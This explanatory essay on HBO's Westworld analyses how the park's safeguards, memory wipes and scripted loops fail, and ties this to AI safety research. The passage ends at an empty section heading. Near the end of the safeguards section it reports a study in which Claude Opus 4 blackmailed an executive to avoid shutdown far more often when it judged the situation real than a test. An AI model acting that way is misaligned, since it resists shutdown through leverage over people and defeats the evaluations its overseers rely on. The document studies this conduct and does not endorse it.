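# Control, updates and prediction in HBO's Westworld: host code, the reveries update and Rehoboam

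## The series and its story in outline

*Westworld* is an American science fiction television series about a theme park where androids entertain human visitors. Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy created it for the cable network HBO, which broadcast 36 episodes in four seasons between October 2016 and August 2022. At the start of the story, engineers control the androids through software. Later, an artificial intelligence called Rehoboam forecasts people's lives and steers them. By the end, about thirty years after the story begins, androids control humans through a parasite and a sound signal.

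Nolan and Joy based the series on the 1973 film of the same name, which the novelist Michael Crichton wrote and directed. The film had already led to a sequel and a short-lived television series, and Bigliardi (2019) recounts their plots in *We Don’t Know Exactly How They Work*, a study of the older versions. In the sequel, *Futureworld* (1976), the company behind the park drugs its visitors, scans them in their sleep and replaces prominent ones with replicas. In the television series, *Beyond Westworld* (1980), a rogue scientist wants a world free of war and hunger, with well-programmed robots in charge. Similar ideas appear in the HBO series, which has secret recordings of visitors, replicas in high office and a man who intends to use a machine to end war.

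HBO cancelled the series on 4 November 2022, after its audience had shrunk with every season. According to the Los Angeles Times' *HBO cancels ‘Westworld’ after four seasons, thwarting creators’ hopes for a fifth* (2022), Nolan had said only a month earlier that he and Joy had "always planned for a fifth and final season", though in 2020 he had said that they had never discussed a number of seasons. The last episode sets up a test whose result never aired, so the ending can't be treated as the makers' final word.

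### What the 1973 film already contained

Crichton's film takes place in a resort called Delos, where visitors pay $1,000 a day to live among robots in a copy of ancient Rome, medieval Europe or the American West. They may shoot the robots or sleep with them. The guns have heat sensors that stop them from firing at humans. Supervisors run the resort from a control room, and technicians repair the damaged robots overnight.

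Then the machines start to fail, and one supervisor notices that the failures spread from robot to robot like an infectious disease. His colleagues doubt it. He answers that these are no ordinary machines, and that the people in the room "don't know exactly how they work". In Bigliardi's summary, computers designed the robots, but in the fuller wording in Paste's *Westworld Saw Machines Supersede Humanity 50 Years Ago*, the supervisor claims this only for "some cases". It is still a striking explanation for a 1973 film to give, that the operators cannot diagnose the fault because no human worked out the design.

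After the warning, the supervisors stop admitting new visitors but let the current ones stay, partly because they believe those visitors are safe and partly because a full closure would damage public confidence. When they finally cut the power, the shutdown seals them in an airtight control room, where they suffocate while the robots keep killing on reserve power. Crichton later said that the film was as much about the decision whether to close the resort as about the robot that runs amok.

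The film never explains the fault. Jimena Escudero Pérez, one of the critics Bigliardi surveys, points out that it could be a simple anomaly or the work of other robots. Bigliardi sees the danger in the operators' mistaken belief that they understand the park well enough to control it completely. The meeting scene supports him fairly well, because the others overrule the one man who admits ignorance. But that man plainly does not share the illusion, which weakens Bigliardi's claim that "everyone" in the story does.

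The HBO series keeps the film's park and company name but changes the source of the trouble. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Westworld*, a reference entry on the series, notes that the film has no counterpart to Robert Ford, the park director who arranges the androids' revolt. In the series, the operators face a colleague who has full access, wants the failure to happen, and controls most of the checks that might have caught an accident like the one the film's operators fail to stop.

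### The park and its people

In the series, the company Delos owns Westworld and several sister parks. The androids are called "hosts" and the paying visitors "guests". Guests may do anything to hosts, including kill them, but hosts are programmed not to harm guests. Staff repair the hosts, wipe their memories and send them back to play the same roles.

Arnold Weber and Robert Ford invented the hosts. Arnold came to believe that the hosts could become conscious and that guests would abuse them. Shortly before the park opened, he ordered a host to kill the other hosts and then him, hoping that the scandal would keep the park closed. The park opened anyway, and Ford is still running it more than three decades later, when the main story begins.

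Bernard Lowe heads programming under Ford and is responsible for how hosts behave. Bernard is himself a host whom Ford built in Arnold's likeness, but he does not know this for most of the first season. Theresa Cullen heads quality assurance, the department that is supposed to keep the park safe and on script. Charlotte Hale represents the Delos board, which wants to obtain Ford's research and remove him.

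The two most important hosts are Dolores Abernathy and Maeve Millay. Dolores, who killed Arnold, is the oldest host still in service and plays a rancher's daughter. Maeve plays the madam of a saloon. The most important guest is William, who first visits as a shy young man and ends up on the Delos board. In old age he roams the park tormenting hosts, and for most of the first season viewers know him only as the Man in Black.

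From the end of season two, some characters have host doubles, since hosts can look like anyone. The human Charlotte Hale is dead by season three, and the "Charlotte Hale" of seasons three and four is a host with her face and a copy of Dolores's mind. A host replica of William works for the host Hale.

### The four seasons

**Season one (2016)** takes place inside the park. Ford issues a software update, the "reveries", and some hosts begin to recover memories that the staff had erased. Bernard and Theresa investigate the odd behaviour separately and grow to distrust each other. Theresa and Hale smuggle out Ford's research and stage a demonstration to prove that his update makes hosts dangerous. Ford responds by having Bernard kill Theresa. Maeve, who has realised she is a host, gets two technicians to change her settings and plans an escape, then turns back to look for a host she remembers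 as her daughter. At a gala for the board, Ford announces a new storyline. Dolores shoots him in the head, and hosts open fire on the guests.

Season one interleaves several time periods, but viewers don't learn this until late in the season. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction places the early scenes at about 2025 and most of the season at about 2055. William's first visit and the Man in Black's wanderings appear simultaneous but are some thirty years apart, and the finale reveals that the two are the same man. Jeffrey Wright plays both Arnold and Bernard, so it is easy to mistake which period a scene belongs to. Hosts also remember in perfect detail, so a memory on screen looks exactly like the present.

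Early in the season, Arnold's death passes for an accident. Bernard and Theresa therefore assess a handful of glitches without knowing, as Ford does, that a host killed Arnold, one of its makers, on his own instruction more than thirty years before. The first and most important case was hidden from them, which a viewer who has seen the finale can easily forget when blaming them for missing a pattern.

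**Season two (2018)** follows the revolt. Dolores leads one group of hosts in killing guests and staff, Maeve searches for her daughter, and Delos sends in armed security teams. Dolores and Bernard reach the Forge, a hidden archive where Delos stores models of its guests, built from secret recordings of their behaviour in the park. The company hoped to sell a kind of immortality by putting human minds into host bodies. Some hosts escape into the Sublime, a virtual world that humans cannot enter. William, no longer sure who is a host, kills his daughter because he believes she is one. Dolores leaves the island in a host body that looks like Hale's, carrying the control units of several other hosts.

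**Season three (2020)** moves to the outside world three months later. A data company, Incite, owns Rehoboam, which Engerraund Serac built to keep humanity from destroying itself. As boys, he and his brother survived the nuclear destruction of Paris. Serac confines people whose behaviour the system cannot manage, including his brother. Caleb Nichols, an army veteran who gets by on construction work and petty crime, learns from Dolores that Rehoboam has predicted his suicide and has kept him from better work because of this. He joins her. One of her copies then sends everyone in the world Rehoboam's file on them, and riots follow. Serac promises to reunite Maeve with her daughter if she fights Dolores, but Maeve changes sides at the end. Caleb takes command of Rehoboam and has it deleted.

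**Season four (2022)** opens seven years later. The host with Hale's face is replacing politicians with copies and infecting humans with a fly-borne parasite that makes them obey certain sounds. The story then jumps 23 years. Her plan has worked, and people in the cities live out storylines that hosts have set for them while towers broadcast the controlling signal. A writer named Christina composes the storylines, believing she is working on video games. She turns out to be a program built from Dolores's mind. A small resistance, which Bernard and Maeve join, gathers "outliers", people the signal no longer controls. The host replica of William then rewrites the broadcast so that people attack one another, and both humans and hosts head for extinction. In the last scenes Dolores, now inside the Sublime, rebuilds the original park there to test one last time whether either kind of mind deserves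 to continue.

### Three terms, and what a story can prove

Someone controls a person or a machine to the extent that they can determine what it does. They may do this by commanding it, rewriting it, or quietly removing its other options, as Rehoboam does when it keeps Caleb out of better jobs.

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices, without their consent, for that person's own good. A parent who hides matches from a child is acting paternalistically. Paternalism becomes controversial when it is applied to competent adults, and Serac applies it to nearly everyone.

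Gradual disempowerment is humanity's loss of influence as governments, companies and other institutions step by step stop needing human work and judgment. It can happen without a villain or a moment of defeat, unlike most of the events of season four, in which a single host plans and carries out a conquest.

Westworld is fiction, so it can illustrate an argument but isn't evidence for one. Rehoboam's forecasts are good because Nolan, Joy and their writers decided they would be, which doesn't show that data on real people would support such forecasts. The writers also chose to have riots follow the release of the files, so the riots don't show how real people would react. But a long, detailed story can make an argument more specific. "An AI should manage society to prevent war" sounds different once somebody has to decide that a particular veteran may not have a better job.

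Critics' readings should also be kept separate from events on screen. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction likens Ford to Prospero, the magician who directs everyone else in Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, and treats his control over the plot as nearly absolute. In the finale, Ford does tell Dolores and Bernard that he spent 35 years preparing the hosts to fight back. But the idea that he foresaw each turn along the way is an inference, and Maeve's decision to turn back from her escape is one reason to be cautious about it.

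## The rules and commands that restrain the hosts

Westworld's staff work among machines that could kill them. They rely on six main safeguards, all of which fail at some point in the first season. Engineers wrote a ban on harming people into the hosts' core code, which nobody is meant to override. The park's guns cannot seriously injure a guest. Staff can stop a host with a spoken phrase. Hosts cannot perceive things that would reveal what they are. Technicians wipe the hosts' memories, and interviewers question any host that behaves oddly.

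### The ban on harming people

In the first episode, the town's sheriff seizes up in front of two guests, and Theresa Cullen asks whether guests are in danger. According to TVmaze's *The Original Recap*, Bernard Lowe assures her that hosts cannot violate their core programming and harm a guest. Hosts are also restricted in using weapons. In the third episode, Teddy Flood, a host who plays a gunslinger, hands Dolores a revolver, but she cannot pull the trigger because staff have not given her character permission to use one.

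Hosts also have a duty to protect guests. Jonathan Nolan told Rotten Tomatoes that they have a "Good Samaritan" reflex. If a drunken guest is heading for a cliff edge, a nearby host will probably find a way to steer him back without breaking character.

Ashley Stubbs, the head of security, has less faith in these restraints than Bernard. According to Castleton's (2016) summary of Stubbs's exchange with the programmer Elsie Hughes, in *'Westworld' Grapples with the 'Voice of God'*, one line of code is all that keeps the hosts from attacking people. The two are going to fetch a woodcutter host that has wandered off. They find him in a ravine, and Stubbs starts sawing off his head for analysis. The woodcutter wakes, climbs out and lifts a boulder over Elsie, then smashes it into his own head. Castleton cannot decide whether a protection for humans kicked in or the host was destroying evidence,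 and The Week's *Westworld recap* leaves the same two possibilities open. If it was the protection, the ban on harming people held after everything else had failed, so the scene is poor evidence that the ban is unreliable.

Dolores breaks the weapons restriction in the same episode. A bandit called Rebus drags her into a barn, she hears a voice tell her to kill him, and she shoots him. Rebus is a host, so she has not yet broken the ban on harming humans. Bernard does that in the seventh episode, when he beats Theresa to death on Ford's orders, which shows that Ford can override the ban.

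The massacre in the finale has a different explanation. According to Fandom, a fan-written encyclopedia, the first episode of season two reveals that Ford had programmed the hosts to "read" all humans as hosts. The ban on harming humans depends on hosts recognising them, and hosts may shoot other hosts. On this account, the ban was still in place but no longer protected the guests.

### The guns

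Nolan wanted guests to feel something when a host shot them, so the series replaces the film's heat sensors with "simunitions", which sting a little when they hit. He likened them to the rounds the US military uses in training. In the first episode, Teddy repeatedly shoots the Man in Black, who just smiles.

Nolan placed the safety feature in the bullets rather than the guns. Guests kill hosts with the same guns, so something has to set how hard each bullet hits. A clause in Delos's terms of service, quoted by The Independent, mentions "proprietary safeguards related to bullet velocity". According to Fandom, the guns fire ordinary bullets at hosts and low-velocity rounds at humans.

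The guns therefore depend on the same distinction between hosts and humans as the ban. Fandom explains that once the hosts read humans as hosts, their weapons became lethal to guests as well. Ford thus removed two apparently separate safeguards, the ban and the ammunition, with one change. If the guns had had their own sensors, as in Crichton's film, he would have needed a second change.

Safe ammunition also doesn't stop hosts from hurting people with their hands or teeth. Bernard kills Theresa without a gun, and in the finale, as Digital Trends recounts, the host outlaw Armistice bites off a technician's finger.

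Delos has one physical safeguard. Every host has an explosive in a neck vertebra, which goes off if the host leaves the park. Maeve gets around it by burning her body, so that technicians have to build her a new one, which has no explosive. This requires no change to her core code, but she needs help from people in the repair shop.

### Spoken commands

Staff can halt a host by telling it to freeze all motor functions, or put it to sleep with a phrase about "a deep and dreamless slumber". Other phrases turn off its emotions or its accent. In an emergency, a person can use these commands faster than a control tablet, and from across a room. Ford tells Bernard that the commands are left over from Arnold's abandoned attempt to make the hosts conscious by having them hear their programming as an inner voice.

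The Week calls voice programming "a rather obvious vulnerability", because a machine that people can program by speaking might learn to program itself or other machines the same way. The ninth episode partly supports this. When Bernard tries to call for help while questioning Maeve, she orders him to freeze and he does, according to TVmaze's *The Well-Tempered Clavier Recap*. The scene shows that the command doesn't need a human speaker, but not that any host could have given it, because technicians had already altered Maeve's settings.

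Hosts also wake when they should be asleep. Elsie puts the woodcutter into sleep mode, but he wakes and knocks Stubbs down. An episode earlier, Maeve wakes during a repair that TVLine's *Westworld Recap* (2016) compares to major abdominal surgery, and she runs off holding her wound closed with one hand.

The most public failure of the commands is the least reliable as evidence. In the seventh episode, Theresa and Charlotte Hale show Ford and Bernard what his update has supposedly done. They have another host beat Clementine, a saloon host, then reset her memory and repeat the scene. This time Clementine attacks first and smashes the other host's head. Stubbs orders her to freeze, but she keeps coming, and he shoots her. According to TVmaze's *Trompe L'Oeil Recap*, Bernard later tells Theresa that the whole test was a sham. The demonstration therefore cannot show that the update made hosts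 ignore commands. If Theresa's team rigged Clementine's disobedience too, then people with access could switch off the command in a chosen host, which would be just as worrying for park security.

### Blocked perception

A host that sees a photograph of a modern city, or its own blueprint, says, "It doesn't look like anything to me." Ford explains to Theresa that hosts cannot see the things that will hurt them. The block keeps the hosts believing in their world, which protects the guests' holiday. In the seventh episode, Bernard uses the block to check the outlaw Hector by showing him images of the outside world, and Hector sees nothing in them.

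Hosts aren't meant to notice signs of the outside world, but this restraint fails as early as the first episode. Dolores's father, Peter Abernathy, finds a photograph of a woman in modern clothes. It doesn't trouble Dolores, but Peter is still on the porch with it the next morning, and he tells his daughter to get away because "Hell is empty". The restraint sometimes fails in Dolores too. In the fifth episode, Refinery29 (2016) notes, the guest William mentions "the real world" in passing, and she asks him what he means.

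In Theresa's last scene, Bernard leads her to a hidden laboratory where Ford has been building hosts. Among the papers she finds a design drawing of Bernard and shows it to him. He gives the stock answer, and Doux Reviews (2016) describes shock and then fear in Theresa's face as she realises that she is alone with a host in an unknown place. The block works perfectly, which makes things worse because Bernard, as head of programming, is the employee best placed to raise the alarm about a secret host among the staff, and he cannot see the proof.

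### The memory wipe

Guests can return to the same host day after day because technicians wipe its memory between stories. The wipe keeps the host in character and removes any reason for it to fear or resent a particular person. But Bernard tells Elsie in the first episode that purged memories remain in a host until something overwrites them, and Ford's reveries update draws on those memories.

As a fallback for memories that a wipe misses, hosts are given the concept of a nightmare, so a host that remembers the repair shop should dismiss it as a bad dream. Romper points out that this goes badly with Maeve, who dreams of a former role while in sleep mode and then wakes herself up. A bandit called Walter does more damage, shooting several hosts in the first episode. Elsie later works out that his victims had killed him in earlier storylines. Although his wipe had failed, the ban on harming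 humans still held, and he doesn't hurt the two guests cowering nearby.

In *Westworld Op-Ed*, Conn (2016) asked Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, about the hosts. Riedl described how the first failure could lead to the second in machines that learn by trial and error from rewards and penalties. If technicians erase all of a machine's memories each night, yesterday's penalties have no effect today. If some memories survive, the machine may learn to avoid the people it associates with penalties, and one that can plan might end up "acting in advance to stop humans from harming them". This requires only a partial memory and a goal of avoiding penalties, not resentment or consciousness.

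### The diagnostic interview and the fly

Fandom's *The Original* describes how Stubbs questions Dolores after Peter's breakdown. She is in distress when staff bring her back online, so Stubbs switches off her emotions. She says she is in a dream and is terrified. An interviewer's standard reply is that she has nothing to fear as long as she answers correctly. Stubbs asks whether she has ever questioned the nature of her reality, and what her father whispered to her. She repeats the whisper, "These violent delights have violent ends", and says it means nothing to her. She also says she has never lied and would never hurt a living thing.

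Stubbs is satisfied. Staff return Dolores to the ranch, where a different host now plays her father. On the porch, a fly lands on her neck and she kills it.

At the start of the episode, a fly walked down Dolores's face and over her open eye, and she did not react. In TVLine's *Westworld EPs Dish Dolores' Decision, Ford's Plan, Other Parks And Season 2* (2016), Lisa Joy said that flies were the only creatures in the park that nobody had programmed, and called Dolores's later slap at a fly "a harbinger of things to come".

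Dolores may have lied to Stubbs, or she may have believed her answer and been wrong about herself. Something in her may have changed overnight, or she may not think of flies when somebody mentions living things. Many gentle people swat flies, so the slap alone is weak evidence of whether she would attack a guest.

Stubbs cannot tell these cases apart, because she gives the same answer in all of them. The problem is clearest with the question about lying, since honest and dishonest hosts will both say they have never lied. If both are equally likely to say it, the answer should leave Stubbs as confident as he was before he asked. He has also told her that she is safe if she gives the correct answers, which a host that remembered an earlier session would know.

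By the fifth episode, the innocent explanations are harder to believe. Ford questions Dolores and asks whether Arnold has been speaking to her again. She says they last spoke on the day Arnold died. After Ford leaves, she says, "He doesn't know. I didn't tell him anything." Refinery29 interprets this as deliberate concealment, and it's hard to interpret it any other way.

Bernard does better with Maeve in the ninth episode because he checks her account against a recording of her reactions. Maeve has cut the throat of a replacement Clementine. Inverse reports that she blames an error that set off her Good Samaritan reflex because Clementine seemed about to harm guests. The recording confirms that she perceived a threat, but it also shows intense grief, which she can't explain. Bernard then looks at her settings and asks who changed them. Within minutes he has learned more than Stubbs learned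 from Dolores, but then Maeve freezes him.

### Six safeguards with the same weak points

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published Conn's op-ed on its website on 6 December 2016, two days after the finale. Conn objects that one man can make any update he likes without a safety check, and that only a single line of code protects the humans. She connects the park to real worries about AI: a "bad agent" who uses AI to hurt people, small glitches that turn deadly, and code that lacks redundancy (backups that still work when the first protection fails).

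Delos has several protections, so it isn't literally true that the system lacks redundancy. But most of them run on the hosts' own software, so they can fail for the same reason. The ban on harming people and the ammunition both depend on how hosts classify people. The spoken commands and the perception block work only while the host's mind processes them as its designers intended, and the diagnostic interviews rely on answers from that same mind. When the memory wipe fails, a host may remember its previous interviews and things the perception block would have kept from it.

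The same few people also control the safeguards. Ford can override the ban with a sentence, and Bernard, who is supposed to check Ford's work, is a host who obeys him. Theresa's department can pull hosts from service but cannot properly inspect the system. According to SlashFilm's *'Westworld' Spoiler Review*, Ford refuses to back up his data outside the park, and Delos does not know how a significant part of it operates.

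Inverse's *How Do We Get to 'Westworld?'* considers where the designers might have put the hosts' "rigid, Asimov-style rules". (Isaac Asimov wrote stories about robots whose first law forbids them to injure a human.) Hosts could find and rewrite the rules if they were stored in the part of the system that learns. If the rules were locked away elsewhere, somebody with access would have to set the hosts free. Locking them away is safer against the hosts, but in Westworld the man with access wants the revolt.

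### How developers restrain AI models

Today's language models have no single line of code like the one Stubbs can imagine protecting him. Engineers train a model on examples and feedback, adjusting billions of numbers to make the behaviour they want more likely, and they use written principles to describe that behaviour. OpenAI publishes its principles in the Model Spec, first released in May 2024, which sets some firm rules and leaves the cases they don't settle to the model's judgment. Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which relies mostly on values and judgment but includes a short list of absolute prohibitions.

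Even those prohibitions reach the model mainly through training. A model can therefore break one even if nobody has tampered with it, whereas in Westworld the clearest violations trace back to Ford. Developers can add separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Such a filter is closer to real redundancy than anything inside the hosts, provided that it doesn't miss the same things the model does. Insiders are a danger for models too, because somebody with full access to a model can train its restraint away.

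Stubbs's trouble with the interview also applies to AI models, and researchers have measured a version of it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions gave models control of a fictional company's email. One scenario tested whether a model would blackmail an executive after learning that he was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, to consider first whether it was in a test or a real situation, then sorted its responses by its conclusion. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the cases where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test.

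The researchers did not assign those beliefs at random, so something else about the responses may account for part of the gap. They had also prompted the model to think about testing, which developers normally would not do. Still, the difference is large, and a tester who saw only the second group would have thought the model far safer than it was.

Dolores's case is weaker evidence of the same problem. A night passes between her interview and her killing the fly, so she may have changed in the meantime, while Opus 4 faced the same scenario each time. The researchers could also read the model's written reasoning, and Stubbs had no equivalent. That reasoning is useful only if it reflects what drives the model's behaviour. Bernard's recording of Maeve is the better precedent because it did not depend on what she chose to tell him.

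## Loops: scripted days with limited improvisation

The safeguards only rule out certain actions. Delos's writers decide what a host does all day by giving it a loop, a routine that it repeats with small improvisations until staff reset it.

### What goes into a loop

A loop starts from a role, which gives the host goals and a schedule. When Ford examines Peter Abernathy, Dolores's malfunctioning father, he asks for his "drives" and "itinerary". Peter's drives are to tend his herd, look after his wife and protect Dolores. According to Fandom, he has played this part for ten years. Before that he was a sheriff, and earlier still he led a desert cult and liked to quote Shakespeare.

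The role also has a backstory. *What Is Your Character's Cornerstone?*, in Writer's Digest, quotes the programmer Elsie as saying that backstories "anchor the host" and are its cornerstone. Bernard's cornerstone is the death of a son who never existed. Ford invented the boy because Arnold had suffered a similar loss. According to Time, tragic cornerstones have generally produced the most lifelike hosts.

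Most hosts seem to manage without a traumatic backstory. Favard, in *The maze wasn't made for you*, finds only two who appear to have one by default: Bernard, and the outlaw Armistice, the sole survivor of a massacre. The others are stock figures such as the friendly cowboy and the rancher's daughter. Peter's defining memory seems happy, since he tells Dolores that his wild younger self disappeared the day he became her father.

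A new backstory can change other hosts' days too. In the third episode, Ford gives Teddy an old enemy called Wyatt. According to Trammell's recap for Starry Mag, Teddy now has a harder edge, and the next day he scares off men who are bothering Dolores. When the sheriff brings news of Wyatt, Teddy leaves with the sheriff at once, so Dolores goes home alone on the night bandits attack the ranch.

Within a loop, hosts are capable of what Felix, a technician who helps Maeve, calls "minor improvisation". When he shows Maeve a tablet on which her sentences branch out as she speaks them, she freezes. Dolores better illustrates how far improvisation can go, because she adapts scripted material to a situation its writer never had in mind. When Bernard offers to remove her grief for her parents, she answers that the pain is all she has left of them. He asks who wrote that line, and in The Mary Sue's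 recap of the episode, she explains that she adapted it from a scripted speech about love.

### Dolores's day as a state diagram

A state diagram lists the situations a system can be in and the events that move it from one to the next. HBO published a similar chart for Dolores on a marketing website designed to look like Delos's staff pages. Business Insider India's *This flowchart shows how the looped narratives work in 'Westworld' for robots* (2016) describes each branch. The table combines the chart with details from the first episode.

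| State | What follows without a guest | What a guest can change |
|---|---|---|
| Dolores wakes at the ranch | She talks to her father on the porch and rides to the town of Sweetwater | Visit the ranch or stop her on the road |
| Errands in town | She drops a can of milk beside her horse | Approach her first, or keep Teddy busy |
| The dropped can | Teddy picks it up, or she does | Pick it up, then court her or threaten her |
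| Afternoon | She rides out with Teddy, or paints by the river | Join her, or go home with her for dinner |
| Return to the ranch | A quiet evening, or an attack by bandits | Ride with the bandits or defend the family |
| The attack | Her parents die; Teddy may beat the bandits | Decide who survives and what happens to Dolores |
| Reset | Staff repair her if necessary, and she wakes in her bed | Only the timing, by killing her early |

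Dolores says in the first episode that "just one chance encounter" could change her whole life. Her writers create the opportunity for one by having her drop a can at the same spot every day, which gives any passer-by a reason to speak to her.

The episode shows three versions of this day. In the first, Teddy picks up the can, and he and Dolores return after dark to find the bandits Rebus and Walter at the ranch and her parents dead. Teddy kills both bandits. The Man in Black then kills Teddy and drags Dolores into the barn to rape her.

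In the second version, a returning guest called Clarence changes Dolores's whole day without speaking to her. He recruits Teddy as a guide, so Teddy never reaches her. The Man in Black picks up the can but has other plans for the evening. Dolores paints by the river, meets a family with a small boy and gets home safely.

No guest causes the third version of Dolores's day, which HBO's flowchart doesn't include. She finds her father still staring at the photograph he picked up the evening before, and gallops into town for a doctor.

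The third version also makes it hard to say when a loop ends. On the flowchart, the story resets when Dolores goes to sleep, but Peter has sat on the porch all night with his photograph. Donnerborg and Vukotic (2019) write in *These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends* that a loop restarts at the end of the day if the host has not interacted with a guest, which suggests that it can continue if the host has. Some loops last longer than a day. The outlaw Hector normally waits three days in a prison cell before his gang breaks him out.

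The loops of different hosts have to fit together, and Wyrd Smythe's blog post *Westworld: Looping Dolores* (2018) finds a gap when it tries to work out what happens if no guest turns up. Teddy meets Dolores, takes her home and may well kill the bandits, which would leave the two alive with nothing scripted to do. Smythe's reconstruction is partly guesswork, but it fits a park whose writers care about what guests will see. Hutchinson's *Here's How Dolores's Narrative Resets in 'Westworld'* notes that the flowchart highlights the attack as its focal point, and the attack is where a guest has the most to do.

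### How staff steer the stories

Lee Sizemore, the head of narrative, sells guests "complete immersion in 100 interconnected narratives". The park has 1,400 guests at the time. He tells Theresa that the overall story adjusts if she removes one host, but that removing 200 at once would be a disaster.

Theresa decides to recall the hosts anyway, using a story as cover. Sizemore brings Hector's saloon robbery forward by a week and makes it twice as bloody, so that guests will see nothing odd in so many hosts disappearing. He also writes Hector a new speech, but a guest shoots Hector in the neck before he can deliver it. The delighted guest then has his picture taken with the corpse. The robbery succeeds as cover for the recall, though Sizemore is disappointed.

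Controllers also intervene while a story is running. In Fandom's *Dissonance Theory*, an account of the fourth episode, staff jam the gang's guns to cut a later robbery short because new guests will arrive in 20 minutes. They also approve a small explosion that the Man in Black needs to break out of jail.

Monitors raise an alert when a host strays, which is why Elsie and Stubbs go looking for the missing woodcutter. Straying doesn't necessarily mean a host is faulty, because guests pay for the right to lead hosts away from their routines. In the fourth episode, an employee warns Stubbs that Dolores may be off her loop, but says it is hard to tell because Ford's new storyline has disrupted so much. In another scene, a host tries to take Dolores back to the ranch but gives up when William says she is with him.

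The editing makes the second scene look like the response to the first. But William's visit is about thirty years before Stubbs's time as head of security, so the scenes may show separate events. The retrieval still exposes a weakness in the monitoring, because a malfunctioning host looks legitimate as soon as a guest vouches for it. William's companion Logan makes the opposite mistake by assuming that the park sent Dolores to give William something to care about.

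Season two gives another reason the loops stayed unchanged for years. CinemaBlend's *Westworld Explained Why The Hosts Were Kept In The Same Narrative Loops* explains that the hosts served as the control group while Delos studied its guests.

### A game designer's assessment

Emily Short, who designs interactive fiction, reviewed the first season in *These Violent Delights* on emshort.blog. She found its story design competent enough to support the plot but not exemplary.

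Short recognised that several storylines use a structure designers call branch and bottleneck, in which the player's choices split the story and later events bring the branches back together. In her example, townspeople may shoot a bandit soon after he arrives, or he may get away with a safe, then fall out with other bandits and die anyway. This saves the writers from creating a new ending for every choice. Short also noticed stories that repair themselves, since several characters can fill the same part.

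Peter's replacement is a clear case of such a repair, since the new host speaks his lines and Dolores reacts exactly as before. The woodcutter's camp shows what happens when nobody can take over a part. After the killings in Sweetwater, staff restricted which hosts could handle weapons, including axes, so none of the woodcutter's companions could replace him. With him gone, they argue over the unlit campfire and cannot move on because, in the words of Vice's *The Third Episode of Westworld Was Skull Crushing and Intense*, "No one else was programmed to chop."

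Short saw no system for tracking what each guest knows. Guests walk in and out of one another's scenes, mishear things and give away plots, yet each of them needs enough information to follow a story to a satisfying end. When Hector's speech is lost, for example, Sizemore just sulks, although somebody would have to find another way to give guests any clue it contained.

She also thought the park lacked pacing and tutoring for guests of different abilities, but the series shows more of both than she acknowledges. Clarence remembers Teddy showing him around on an earlier visit and calls the country near town "level one". In the third episode, Teddy takes a new guest through a simple gunfight. HBO's flowchart, which comes from the marketing site rather than an episode, has separate branches for "skilled" and "amateur" guests who join the attack on the ranch.

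Her practical objections are harder to answer. Guests pay $40,000 a day, but she estimates that the average guest does millions of dollars' worth of damage. Somebody also has to replace the windows, fill the bullet holes and disinfect the saloon before the next performance. A commenter on her post suggested that the hosts might clean up as part of their routines. That would help with the broken glass, but it wouldn't explain how hosts with severe damage get back to work so quickly.

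### How rare deviations add up

Theresa expects hosts to stay in their loops with only minor deviations. Even if serious deviations are very rare, a large park that runs for decades will have many. The series gives no rate, so suppose each host has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously straying on any day.

If a host has a 1 in 10,000 chance of straying on any given day, its chance of never straying in thirty years, or about 10,950 days, is 0.9999^10,950. That is about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance of at least one deviation. For 1,000 hosts, the expected number of deviations over the thirty years is 1,000 × 10,950 ÷ 10,000 = 1,095, or roughly one every ten days. In the series, Bernard says that the 200 or so updated hosts are about 10% of the population, so there must be around 2,000 hosts, which doubles the expected total to 2,190.

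The 67% assumes independence, meaning that what a host did yesterday has no effect on what it will do today. The total of 1,095 requires only that the average rate stays at 1 in 10,000. Ten hosts that each strayed once every hundred days would produce the same total if the other 990 never strayed.

The memory wipe makes independence plausible because a wiped host starts every morning in the same condition. The fourth episode shows how this changes when Maeve retains a memory. She remembers a figure in a protective suit, draws it, and goes to hide the drawing under a floorboard, where she finds many copies of the same picture. She had made this discovery repeatedly and forgotten it each time. This time she remembers it, questions Hector about the figure, and has him dig into her abdomen for a bullet she remembers, which he finds.

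If a host remembers straying, its first deviation may make the next one more likely. If the daily chance rises to 1 in 1,000 after the first deviation, the average wait for the second falls from about 27 years to less than three, and the total of 1,095 is too low.

Hosts can also affect one another. Peter whispers a line from Shakespeare to Dolores, she repeats it to Maeve, and in Favard's reading the words activate Maeve. Deviations would then come in clusters, and Sizemore says the park's stories can absorb the loss of one host but not of 200 at once.

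Bernard is reassured that the park has had no critical failure in over thirty years. If there had always been 2,000 hosts, that would be about 22 million host-days without one. Assuming the days are independent, this would put each host's daily risk of critical failure below about 1 in 7 million, at 95% confidence. But staff were erasing the hosts' memories during that time, so the record is a poor guide to hosts that can remember.

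### Characters run by language models

Researchers have since built simulated townspeople that rely on memory instead of losing it every night. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, O'Brien and colleagues placed 25 characters in a small virtual town and used a language model to decide their actions. Each character began with a paragraph about their job and relationships, much like a host's role. The characters planned their day and changed the plan when something came up. The program kept a written log of each character's experiences, retrieved entries that were recent, important or relevant, and periodically had the model draw broader conclusions from them.

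The researchers gave one character, a café owner, the wish to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days the news reached 12 others, and five of the 12 characters she invited came. Nobody had scripted the invitations or the arrivals, whereas Sizemore would have written both. Human judges found the characters more believable with the full system than when the researchers removed memory, planning and the ability to draw conclusions. The characters made some mistakes, such as walking into shops that had closed for the day.

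That experiment used a now outdated model from the early ChatGPT period. A later experiment is more relevant to independence. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired language-model agents at random, asked both to choose a name from a list, and rewarded them if they chose the same one. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, and nobody told them that they belonged to a larger group.

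Whole groups nevertheless settled on a single name. Some groups favoured particular names even when agents with no history showed no preference, so testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed the bias. A few agents that always gave a different name could also get the rest to adopt it. A short memory and repeated meetings were enough to make the agents' behaviour interdependent, although choosing names is far simpler than living in a town.

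## The reveries update and how the staff responded

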